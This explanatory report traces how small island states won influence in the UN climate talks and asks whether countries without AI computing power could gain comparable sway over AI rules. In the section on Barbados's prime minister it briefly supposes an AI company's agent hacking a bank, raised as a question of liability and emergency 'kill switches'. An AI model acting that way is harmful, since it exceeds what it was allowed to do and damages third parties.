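# Small island states and the High Ambition Coalition in climate talks, and whether countries without AI computing power could gain similar influence

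## The countries, the negotiating groups and the rules of the UN climate talks

Small island states have considerable influence over climate diplomacy, though they contribute very little to climate change. They helped to get the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the 2015 Paris Agreement, and later helped to obtain a UN fund for climate damage. Yet they hold less than 1% of the world's people, land and economic output and release just 0.2% of its carbon emissions, according to The Economist's *Many small islands have no room for manoeuvre at COP28* (2023). The Stimson Center's *The 1 Percent for Climate* gives a higher estimate of 1% of all greenhouse gas emissions. Bishop, Bouhia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sustaining Development in Small Islands* that, under mainstream theories of international relations, these countries would be the least likely to influence world affairs.

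Most governments are now in a comparable position on artificial intelligence, because their citizens will live with the effects of systems that companies in other countries build. Whether these governments could gain similar influence over the rules for AI depends partly on how the islands gained theirs, which they did within one institution that has unusual rules.

### The convention, the conference and the Paris Agreement

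The UN climate talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments signed at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992 and that took effect in 1994. Its 198 parties, nearly every state in the world plus the European Union, meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). COP1 took place in Berlin in 1995, and COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. Two permanent subsidiary bodies, one for science and technology and one for implementation, prepare much of the text that ministers argue over at the end of each COP.

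The convention itself commits governments to rather little, and the parties have added further treaties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding emission targets. Under the Paris Agreement, every party instead writes its own climate plan and revises it every five years. The parties share the temperature goal, and no party is assigned a portion of it. The parties to the Paris Agreement hold their own formal meeting alongside the COP. According to a guide from SPREP, the Pacific islands' regional environment programme, the same rules of procedure apply to both meetings.

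### Four overlapping groups

Few countries negotiate alone. The UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists 16 official negotiating groups, and a country may belong to several at once. Four alliances are most relevant to the small island states, and one of them is not on the official list.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) was formed in 1990 and has 39 members. AOSIS's *Member States* groups them into the Caribbean, the Pacific, and a third region covering Africa, the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea. Belize, Guyana, Suriname and Guinea-Bissau are members although they are low-lying coastal countries on a mainland. Singapore, also a member, is among the richest countries in the world. Wilkinson and Gmeiner (2025) observe in *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* that the alliance has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter. It does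 have a small staff, which AOSIS lists as a handful of advisers, a finance officer and a media adviser. The chair passes from one member's UN ambassador to another's, and Palau holds it for 2025–2026.

The Least Developed Countries (LDC) Group consists of the states on a UN list of the poorest and most fragile economies. The list shrinks as countries "graduate" from it. Laos left on 24 November 2026, two days after COP31 closed, and WTO (2026) counts 43 remaining members. Bangladesh and Nepal were due to leave on the same day, but the General Assembly postponed their exit to 24 November 2029 (IANS, *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029*, 2026). Some sources, including the UNFCCC's website, still give older counts of 46 or 45.

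Seven states belong to both AOSIS and the LDC Group: Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Kiribati, Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste and Tuvalu. This formal overlap is slowly shrinking. Of the nine countries that have graduated from the LDC category, five are AOSIS members (Cabo Verde, Maldives, Samoa, Vanuatu, and São Tomé and Príncipe). Four of the seven current joint members are also on the path to graduation, and Solomon Islands is due to graduate on 13 December 2027, according to UN DESA (2025).

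Most members of AOSIS and the LDC Group also belong to the Group of 77 and China (G77), which developing countries founded in 1964 and which works across the whole UN system. SPREP counts 134 members, including India and Saudi Arabia. The islands can gain influence when the G77's chair speaks for two-thirds of the world's governments, but only on positions that oil exporters and large emerging economies also accept. On other matters, the smaller groups speak for themselves. A country can belong to several groups at once. Comoros, for example, belongs to AOSIS, the LDC Group, the African Group, the Arab States and the G77, and it shares the last two with Saudi Arabia.

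The High Ambition Coalition (HAC), by contrast, includes both rich and poor countries. The Marshall Islands formed it before the Paris conference and, by the HAC's own account, still convenes it, with support from the advisory organisation Independent Diplomat. Of these groups, only the HAC is missing from the official list, and its members are whichever governments sign its statements. Twenty-two governments signed *COP31 Must Respond to Overshoot* (2026). Seven were AOSIS members and two were LDCs, with Tuvalu counting as both; most of the rest were European. The HAC's *UNGA80* statement of the year before had 23 signatories, but only eleven governments signed both, so "the HAC's position" refers to the position of a changing set of governments.

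### Why decisions need consensus

Unlike most environmental treaties, the climate convention does not let its members vote when they cannot reach consensus, because they never settled a dispute over its rules of procedure. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces the dispute to the months before the first Conference of the Parties (COP1). The convention required COP1 to adopt rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat's draft followed usual UN practice. Under its Rule 42, the parties would seek consensus on matters of substance and, as a last resort, decide by a two-thirds majority.

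Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, objected to any such vote. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel and car industries advised them and passed notes to their delegations during the meetings. AOSIS had already submitted a draft protocol with binding emission targets for rich countries, and a two-thirds vote might one day have adopted it. The United States, France and other donors also wanted a veto over decisions about money, where recipients would have outvoted them, so they insisted on consensus for those decisions.

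For three decades, the parties have applied the draft rules at every session as though they had adopted them, except for Rule 42, which covers voting. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains two competing versions of that rule, in square brackets to show that not all parties accept the text. Rule 41 gives each party one vote, and parties may vote on treaty amendments, which need a three-quarters majority, and on some points of procedure, but they almost never do. Because they have no agreed voting rule for other matters of substance, they decide those by consensus.

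Nobody has defined consensus for these talks either. By custom it means that no party states an objection. The president of the COP looks round the hall, declares that there is none, and brings down the gavel, so much depends on whether the president notices an objection.

### What one small delegation can do

A Pacific island government that wants the COP to take up a new subject can start by proposing an agenda item. Under draft Rule 10, the provisional agenda includes any item that a party proposes in time, and under Rule 12 a late proposal goes into a supplementary agenda. The proposal needs no seconder. The conference must still adopt the agenda, though, and other parties may object to the new item. The presiding officer then holds consultations. If these fail, the presiding officer may propose going ahead without the item or carrying it over to the next session with a footnote, according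 to the UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017). A small state can therefore raise a subject every year with little effort, but it cannot make the conference discuss it.

Once the parties open an item, it is hard to remove from the agenda, because Rule 16 automatically carries unfinished items over to the next session. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* describes how, in June 2026, negotiators failed to finish a text on the global goal for adapting to climate change and deferred it to Antalya. The parties adopted a decision there five months later. Other items keep returning without being settled, such as the adoption of the rules of procedure, which has been on the COP's agenda since 1995.

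Any delegation can also ask during drafting for square brackets around wording it rejects, or around its own wording that others reject. The text is not ready for adoption until the brackets are removed, so someone has to negotiate with the delegation that wants them, by offering different wording or a concession elsewhere, or by dropping the passage. This gives considerable leverage to a country with only a few negotiators and nothing to trade in most other forums.

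Finally, a country can object in the closing plenary, in front of everyone. At Copenhagen in 2009, six countries, including the island state of Tuvalu, opposed the accord that a small group of leaders had put together, and the conference could not formally adopt it. Lone objectors have fared worse. At Cancún in 2010, the president overruled Bolivia, declaring that consensus did not mean unanimity. In Paris, the president adopted the agreement without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. Size does not explain every case, since the president at Doha in 2012 ignored Russia too. Still, a lone small state would be unwise to treat its objection as a veto. It also has to be in the room to object. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the presidency declared the final deal adopted while the small islands' representatives were out of the room, according to The Conversation's *How COP28 failed the world’s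 small islands*.

### What an oil exporter can do

Fossil fuel exporters have the same tools as the islands, but the tools suit them better because an objection keeps things as they are. An exporter that wants no new limits on fossil fuels gets what it wants whenever the talks produce nothing, whereas the islands need an agreed text to get other countries to change what they do. At Katowice in 2018, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" the UN science panel's report on 1.5°C, and the text was not adopted. Saudi Arabia held up work on aircraft emissions for two decades, Depledge says in *How consensus became a veto on climate action* (2026), an article in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*. She argues that the exporters could not have kept this up without political cover from China and India, which have their own reasons to fear new obligations.

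The islands lose influence because the talks have no two-thirds voting rule. If every party voted under such a rule, about 66 could block a decision. AOSIS has too few members to do that alone, but AOSIS and the LDC Group together have 75, while the Arab States have 22. Under the rule that OPEC's members kept from being adopted in 1995, the vulnerable countries could have kept a veto by voting together, and the exporters would have needed allies.

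Countries other than the exporters also defend consensus, and the *Express Tribune* article presents their case fairly. Many developing countries believe it protects their sovereignty. They fear that rich states would assemble majorities to weaken the distinction between the countries that caused most of the warming and the rest, or to attach conditions to climate finance. They add that a government is less likely to carry out a decision adopted over its objection. Consensus has also not prevented all agreement, since the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both passed without a voting rule.

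Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the "Antalya pact", the conference's main political text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. The pact failed, and no better text replaced it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and rely on unnamed sources, so their account of motives needs some caution. They also report that AOSIS and LDC members were split, with a few supporting the EU's demand in the HAC's name and others going to the presidency to oppose it.

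### Who should have a say

These procedures raise an older question about who should take part in making a rule. Under what political theorists call the *all-affected principle*, those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle has obvious appeal for a country that may lose its territory to other people's emissions, but it is hard to apply. A "say" could mean a hearing, a vote or a veto. Who counts as affected also depends on what is decided, and nobody can know that before someone has chosen the people who will decide.

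The rival principle is *membership by capability*, which gives seats to the states that can carry out the activity, because a rule has no effect unless they obey it. A small group of capable states may agree sooner and will understand the technical detail better. Those who bear the harm can then only hope that the members consider their interests.

The climate convention follows neither principle strictly. It admits any state, so the affected take part along with everyone else. The one real concession to vulnerability in its draft rules is a reserved place for small island developing states on the Bureau, the eleven-member committee that helps to run each session. Before COP1, OPEC responded by asking for a matching seat for countries that depend on fossil fuels, and these later got one through an informal understanding. Fossil fuel exporters are affected too, if not by climate change then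 by the policies to limit it.

In AI, the two principles would produce forums with very different members. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running them takes *compute*, meaning large numbers of specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Every country emits some greenhouse gas, but only a handful of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can build a frontier model. A forum that chose its members by capability could therefore include very few governments, and none from AOSIS.

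## Three views of what the islands' record means for AI rules

People draw different lessons from the islands' record for governments that are not *capability-holders*, the states whose companies or agencies can train frontier AI. Some think affected states gain power when every state has a seat, so they want states to negotiate AI rules in a *universal forum*, which is open to all states with equal formal standing. Others expect workable rules only from a *club*, which admits a few invited states, usually the most capable or the most like-minded. A third group advises weak states to ally with stronger ones or bypass the main forum. Few of these people discuss small islands at any length. Most argue about AI directly or about climate policy in general, and the islands' record serves as evidence for or against their arguments.

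### A seat for every state

Ilana Seid, Palau's ambassador to the UN and the chair of AOSIS, said during COP31 that individual islands have little leverage. With one voice, she said, they "can speak pretty loudly and pretty strongly", according to an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'* (2026). A common voice is only useful where others have to listen to it, as in the climate talks, where AOSIS can delay a text. The islands would have no such voice in a club that had no island members.

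Seid was talking about unity, though, and others have taken the step from there to a universal forum for AI. Unity is also hard to keep. Within days of her remark, AOSIS members were on both sides of the dispute over the Antalya pact, if Chatterjee and Kung's account is right.

At the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, according to a UN News report on allAfrica (2026). She added that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, wants small island states included in global AI initiatives from the start. He warned that access to the technology means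 little to a country that cannot use and sustain it, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Bridgetown summit that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the UN had the legitimacy to lead the response because the whole world belongs to it. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, found a similar gap in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. Lack of interest no longer explains the gap, if it ever did. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared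 with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Besides fairness, the case rests on the fact that AI systems can do damage far from where companies build them. Guterres argues that solutions must be as borderless as the risks. He has also warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", in the words of the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). If competition pushes those with AI capability to cut corners, countries outside the race have the clearest interest in stopping it.

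Outsiders may also know things that the developers do not. According to allAfrica, a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The panel recommends that countries test models in their own languages to find these failures. A government that does so would have evidence to support its complaints in the negotiation.

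Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy for technology, told NBC News in 2025 that regulation stays with sovereign governments and that the UN provides "platforms for international cooperation" (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). He rejected critics' claim that the UN wants to regulate AI from above. The same report quotes a Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, who supported a central role for the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China was still open to international oversight within the UN a year later. So one of the two countries with the most advanced AI favours a universal forum, at least in its public statements. Self-interest may be a reason, since China's partners in the G77 hold most of the seats at the UN.

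How much influence a seat gives a small state depends on the rules of procedure. Other countries can outvote a small state in the UN General Assembly, unlike in the climate talks, and the Assembly's resolutions on matters like AI are not binding. Guterres wants governments to agree within a year on a framework that covers testing, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Neither allAfrica nor Xinhua reports any proposal for how governments would decide on it.

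Mottley does not rely on the UN alone, either. In Bridgetown, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. That power would come from contracts and national law, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is a very small customer.

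### Rules among those who can carry them out

Supporters of clubs think the climate talks involve too many parties making the wrong kind of promise. David Victor, a political scientist, set out this criticism in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). A text that nearly 200 governments must accept ends up close to what the least willing of them will tolerate. Governments also promise levels of emissions, which depend on economic growth and fuel prices, instead of policies, which they control. Victor would start with the dozen or so largest emitters. Each would offer a package of policies and say what more it would do if the others did more. Other countries would negotiate their way in later, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a 1947 pact among 23 countries that led to the World Trade Organization.

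In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, asked why any country would join such a group and stay in it. He addresses the problem of free-riding. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide, and one country bears 5% of that damage. Acting alone, the country gains from cutting a tonne only if the cut costs less than $2.50, even though the world as a whole would gain from any cut that costs less than $50.

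Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. In simplified form, a country joins if

A − B < T

where A is the extra cost of cutting emissions at the club's carbon price, B is the benefit that the country itself gets from those cuts, and T is what the tariff would cost it outside the club. Nordhaus modelled this choice for 15 regions. Without a tariff, no group that made serious cuts held together. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought most regions in, although the method worked less well at higher carbon prices.

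Small islands hardly matter in this calculation. They have few emissions to cut, and because the model measures damage in money, the loss of a whole atoll country barely changes the total. Supporters of clubs can reply that the islands would still be better off, because their survival depends on how much the large emitters cut. An effective agreement without the islands would help them more than a weak one that includes them. On this view, the 1.5°C goal is an aspiration, and the collapse at Antalya is the expected result of requiring everybody to agree.

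The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals offers evidence for both clubs and universal forums. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, and it restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Supporters of clubs can cite that small beginning and the trade penalties, while supporters of universal forums can cite the fact that every state has since joined.

#### Clubs for AI

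Victor's argument about numbers is stronger for AI than for climate, because two governments could regulate most of the activity. The penalties are harder to apply to AI, though Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation meets common standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

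Emmanuel Macron, the French president, suggested something similar in a video message to the Bridgetown summit. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets. This condition would serve the same purpose as Nordhaus's tariff, and it would work only if T were large for those outside. The United States and China are the countries such a club most needs, but they already have their own frontier models, and other countries would be worse off if they shut those models out.

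#### What the United States objects to

The US government also opposes a universal forum for AI, but Victor and Nordhaus would not share most of its reasons. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI. He argued that AI policy has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that centralised control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He also compared AI to nuclear power, which he believes fear held back for decades.

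Kratsios also told poorer countries that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He said these countries need access, and he offered them American technology, public finance to pay for it and volunteers to help install it. A government with no AI industry might reasonably prefer this offer to a seat in a UN negotiation that produces little.

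In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US administration also objected to burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct in international AI efforts, and to Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov quotes these passages in *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

*Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, in Robert Wright's newsletter Nonzero, points out that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. Victor and Nordhaus would probably agree, since they wanted small groups in order to get stricter rules across borders. The administration also likes small groups, but it mostly wants fewer rules. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, spoke at a summit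 of Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with AI supply chains. He rejected a global framework, urged partnerships among free-market economies and unveiled a "Declaration on AI Opportunity", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Pax Silica is also a club, but Nordhaus's club exists to make its members accept a cost, while the Pax Silica declaration calls on governments to see AI as an opportunity and not to approach it mainly through restrictions.

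#### Whether the American position changed in 2026

The United States continued to oppose international bodies to govern AI. At the start of September, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). On 22 September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Soon afterwards, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance and that he saw no grounds for pausing development (Anadolu Agency). Trump repeated his opposition in Shenzhen on 19 November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

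The administration did become more willing to deal with other governments directly. In June, Helberg said the administration was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, but had not decided what to do. In September, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump spoke against global regulation the same day.

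US domestic policy also changed. In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government review models before release. In early December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the White House said that American AI companies had promised minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and outside audits of their models' safety. If these commitments hold, they would be a kind of rules, made by the companies and the government able to carry them out.

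The administration is divided over AI, according to Curi (2026) in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. It also does not speak for the American companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN in September to ask for the oversight that Trump was rejecting, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Even so, two capability-holders are dealing with each other while one of them refuses any wider forum, which is very close to what the club view predicts. For an affected state, this is also the least attractive kind of club, because no outsider can see how to get in.

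### Allies, brokers and other routes

The islands have never relied on the COP's procedures alone. The High Ambition Coalition gave some of them European partners, which had the money and emissions they lacked. Vanuatu led a campaign for the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another over climate change, and the court gave its opinion in July 2025. Oil exporters could not block this by withholding consensus at a COP. Some conclude that affected states should spend less effort on the main negotiation and more on finding partners or using other institutions.

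#### Middle powers that build their own

For AI, one version of this advice is aimed at mid-sized economies. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that these countries could build a frontier model together. At present, they can either rely on American or Chinese systems and risk another government restricting their access at any time, or do without and risk falling further behind each year.

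The economic argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training has a large fixed cost, however many people use the model, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost. The cost of running the model rises with use, and each country can pay for its own use. The essay compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Members could therefore train one model jointly and then run it separately, under their own laws. The precedents are Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

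By the essay's own figures, such a group would start far behind. In October 2025, American companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, China 15% and Europe 5%. Talent looks more promising. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that count includes people who left for American companies long ago. The essay also argues that training costs were still affordable but would not remain so. It put the year's AI investment announcements by American technology giants at more than $300 billion. In February 2026, Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year. The EU had committed a little over €20 billion to AI computing.

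Middle powers can also form alliances to push for rules without building anything. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for control of frontier models, and a Finnish minister said the Bridgetown summit had acted on their call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. An island government could sign such a call without spending anything, much as it can sign a High Ambition Coalition statement.

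#### Swing states as brokers

In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics offers a fuller theory of how states between the great powers gain influence. Tran calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with both technological capacity and the freedom to deal with more than one great power. The theory starts from the opacity of AI, since even someone with full access to a large model may be unable to tell why it produced a particular answer. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, and whoever runs trusted institutions for these checks gains authority. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, which leaves room for a third country that both find credible.

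Tran finds a different strategy in each of three countries:

- **South Korea** delays and hedges. Its companies supply more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and more than half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. When Washington restricted exports of chip-making equipment, Seoul obtained waivers for the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.
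- **Singapore** aligns selectively, working with different powers on different subjects. Undersea cables and large data centres make it a hub for the region's data. Its Model AI Governance Framework of 2019 became a template for industry groups.
- **India** translates between camps. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations took up some of that language.

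These cases show different kinds of influence. South Korea won relief for its own companies, which falls short of shaping the rules for AI. India changed the vocabulary, but the effects are unclear. Tran expected India's AI summit in February 2026 to extend the country's role as a broker. Kratsios rejected global governance at that summit. He welcomed the meetings' shift from talking about safety to talking about impact, but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. Tran does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage or that the three governments planned what they achieved.

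The paper offers very little to states with no technical capacity. They fall outside its definition, and all three of its cases have something the great powers would not want to lose. Washington gave South Korea waivers partly because it did not want to push Seoul towards Beijing. It is hard to imagine either power having the same worry about Kiribati. Singapore is a small island state and a member of AOSIS, but Tran traces its influence as a broker to cables, data centres and respected regulators, and most AOSIS members have nothing comparable.

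India's strategy seems the easiest to copy, because reframing a debate requires diplomats rather than chips. Tran lists influence in multilateral negotiations among the sources of swing states' leverage, and says a state need not have all of them. That might leave a narrow opening for a country like Barbados. But Tran attributes part of India's authority to its AI engineers and digital public services. The paper includes no case of a state that had only diplomacy, so it cannot show whether diplomacy would be enough.

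#### Buying together

*The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, by Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state for technology in the Maldives, covers the countries that Tran leaves out. Shareef writes that a small state that needs a digital identity system may find only two credible suppliers, and that its contract is worth very little to either. Its data protection authority may have only one to five technical staff. Such a state has no options to keep open, so advice to follow South Korea's example does not help it.

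Shareef does not think any island country will ever audit a frontier model alone. He recommends that island countries share technical bodies and bargain collectively with suppliers, through regional organisations such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. He has also drafted five requirements for AI systems in public services, including a human reviewer who can overturn automated decisions and advance notice of any model change that affects who qualifies for a service. He hopes to get these requirements into the technical standards of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

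UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on work with eleven countries and territories, gives this route some support. It found that officials make many of the most important decisions about AI in procurement offices and supplier contracts, outside any policy framework. Better contracts would give small states more control over the systems they buy, but would not change what a company trains or how its models affect countries that never bought them. Shareef himself concedes that contracts this small give regulators little leverage.

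### Where the views part

Supporters of a universal forum, a club or an alliance could all accept most of the facts above. They disagree on four questions.

1. What won the climate gains? If the islands' seats and the consensus rule did most of the work, AI rules belong in a similar forum. If rich allies did, or if the large emitters gave up only what cost them little, the forum matters less.
2. Did those gains change what large emitters do? The club view depends heavily on the answer being no. A goal that altered laws and investment would be hard to dismiss as an aspiration, and a fund that pays out very little would be hard to present as a victory.
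3. Does the same leverage exist in AI? The islands had a treaty that almost every state had joined, a scientific panel, a moral claim that people could easily grasp, and a procedure that let them cause delay. States without frontier AI may have some of these, or may have others that the islands lacked, such as their markets.
4. What have states without frontier AI obtained so far? They have already tried UN dialogues, joint declarations, regional pooling and national law. Any commitments that capability-holders would not otherwise have made would be better evidence than an analogy with climate.

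## What won the 1.5°C goal

AOSIS began asking for a 1.5°C limit in 2008, and governments wrote it into a treaty seven years later. More than 100 countries supported the islands when they lost at Copenhagen in 2009, and only slightly more did when they won in Paris in 2015, so the number of supporters cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the people involved attribute the difference to science and the islands' moral claim. Others credit a procedure that made so many countries hard to ignore, or the backing of the European Union and the United States.

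### From Copenhagen to the expert review

The islands were trying to replace a target that Europe had chosen. EU ministers settled on 2°C in 1996 after considering a report by the UN's climate science panel, according to Climate Analytics' *Turning up the heat* (2015), whose author advised St Lucia at the Paris talks. A later report by the same panel set out the likely effects of 2°C of warming, and the governments most at risk began calling for a lower limit.

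On 16 December 2009, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, spoke for AOSIS at Copenhagen and asked for a limit "well below 1.5 degrees". The slogan "1.5 to stay alive" had already spread beyond the islands. According to the American progressive news site Common Dreams (2015), Bruno Sekoli of Lesotho, then chair of the LDC Group, warned that 2°C would leave millions suffering from hunger and water shortages. A few weeks earlier, the Maldives' cabinet had met underwater to draw attention to rising seas.

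A much smaller group then chose the temperature limit. Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone (2023), in *Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"*, reconstruct the conference from interviews with negotiators and other records. The Danish presidency gathered 29 leaders in a room and did not tell about 85 other leaders where the room was. Several small island states had taken part in earlier talks of this kind. But Barack Obama worked out the final compromise with only Brazil, South Africa, India and China, and it set the limit at 2°C.

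Tuvalu and a handful of Latin American governments fought the accord in a twelve-hour closing session, where many delegations were seeing the text for the first time. The spokespersons for AOSIS, the LDC Group and the African Group all urged the conference to adopt it, so Tuvalu was opposing its own alliance as well as the leaders. The conference "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it, and about 140 countries endorsed it within a year. Since fewer than 200 countries take part in the talks, dozens must have accepted 2°C while supporting 1.5°C.

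The islands did get the 1.5°C limit into the accord, whose last paragraph called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider it. *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (Águeda Corneloup and Mol, 2014) follows three of the islands' demands: the 1.5°C limit, money for adaptation and a legally binding outcome. It analyses the islands' leadership styles and arguments, and concludes that moral claims and alliances won them a surprising amount of what they wanted. That conclusion is generous, since the conference chose 2°C and produced no treaty, but it looks more reasonable in hindsight because the assessment became a formal review.

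The parties agreed on that review at Cancún in 2010, when they also formally adopted the 2°C limit. Grenada was still leading AOSIS, and an essay on E-International Relations credits the alliance with helping to secure the review. The delay helped the islands because it set a date for returning to the question and required negotiators to listen to scientists in the meantime, although postponing a dispute usually suits those who want nothing to change.

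They did so in the *structured expert dialogue*, which ran from 2013 to 2015 and involved about 70 experts. In their final report, the experts rejected the idea that 2°C was a safe "guardrail" and expected meaningful differences between 1.5°C and 2°C in the risks from extreme weather and ocean acidification. *A symbolic victory on 1.5 degrees for LDC Group in Paris* (Burley, 2015) summarises the review as also finding that a 1.5°C limit would reduce the risks to food production and from sea level rise. The review did more to discredit 2°C than to establish 1.5°C, because the experts considered the research on 1.5°C less robust and advised governments to treat 2°C as a line to defend while aiming lower.

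### Support before the US joined

The Climate Vulnerable Forum, which the Maldives helped start in 2009, carried the demand to much larger countries, such as Bangladesh and the Philippines. In May 2015 the Philippine climate minister, Mary Ann Lucille Sering, asked how her country could accept more than double the current warming when less than 1°C had already done so much harm. Burley credits the forum's outreach with amplifying the message of the islands and the LDCs.

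Few people outside these groups were still discussing the goal. The EU said it would back only a deal with 2°C as its aim. Common Dreams noted in October 2015 that when Belize submitted a climate plan calling for 1.5°C, the UN climate secretariat said in its press notice that the Paris agreement would help keep warming below 2°C. Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* quoted Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, who thought there was "too much talk about goals" of any kind and wanted stronger national pledges.

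The Pacific islands did not always ask for 1.5°C. In September 2015, a meeting of island leaders called for it in the Suva Declaration. A week later, the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum, which includes Australia and New Zealand, left it out of their climate declaration, according to Griffith University's *Pacific climate diplomacy*. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, told a reporter that month that he wanted warming under 2°C, and "under 1.5 degrees, if possible".

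Even so, 1.5°C stayed in the negotiating text, where the islands and the LDCs had been putting it since talks on a new treaty began at Durban in 2011. The draft of 20 October 2015 contained three options in square brackets: below 2°C; below 2°C or 1.5°C; and below 1.5°C. Negotiators had added the third only that month, at a session in Bonn.

*The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) reports that more than 100 countries supported the 1.5°C goal by the time negotiators reached Paris. Halfway through the conference, Climate Analytics counted 114 supporting governments, nearly three-fifths of the 195 countries there. The United States publicly joined the High Ambition Coalition on 9 December, in the second week. Most of the world's governments had therefore backed 1.5°C before the United States did, and roughly half had backed it six years earlier.

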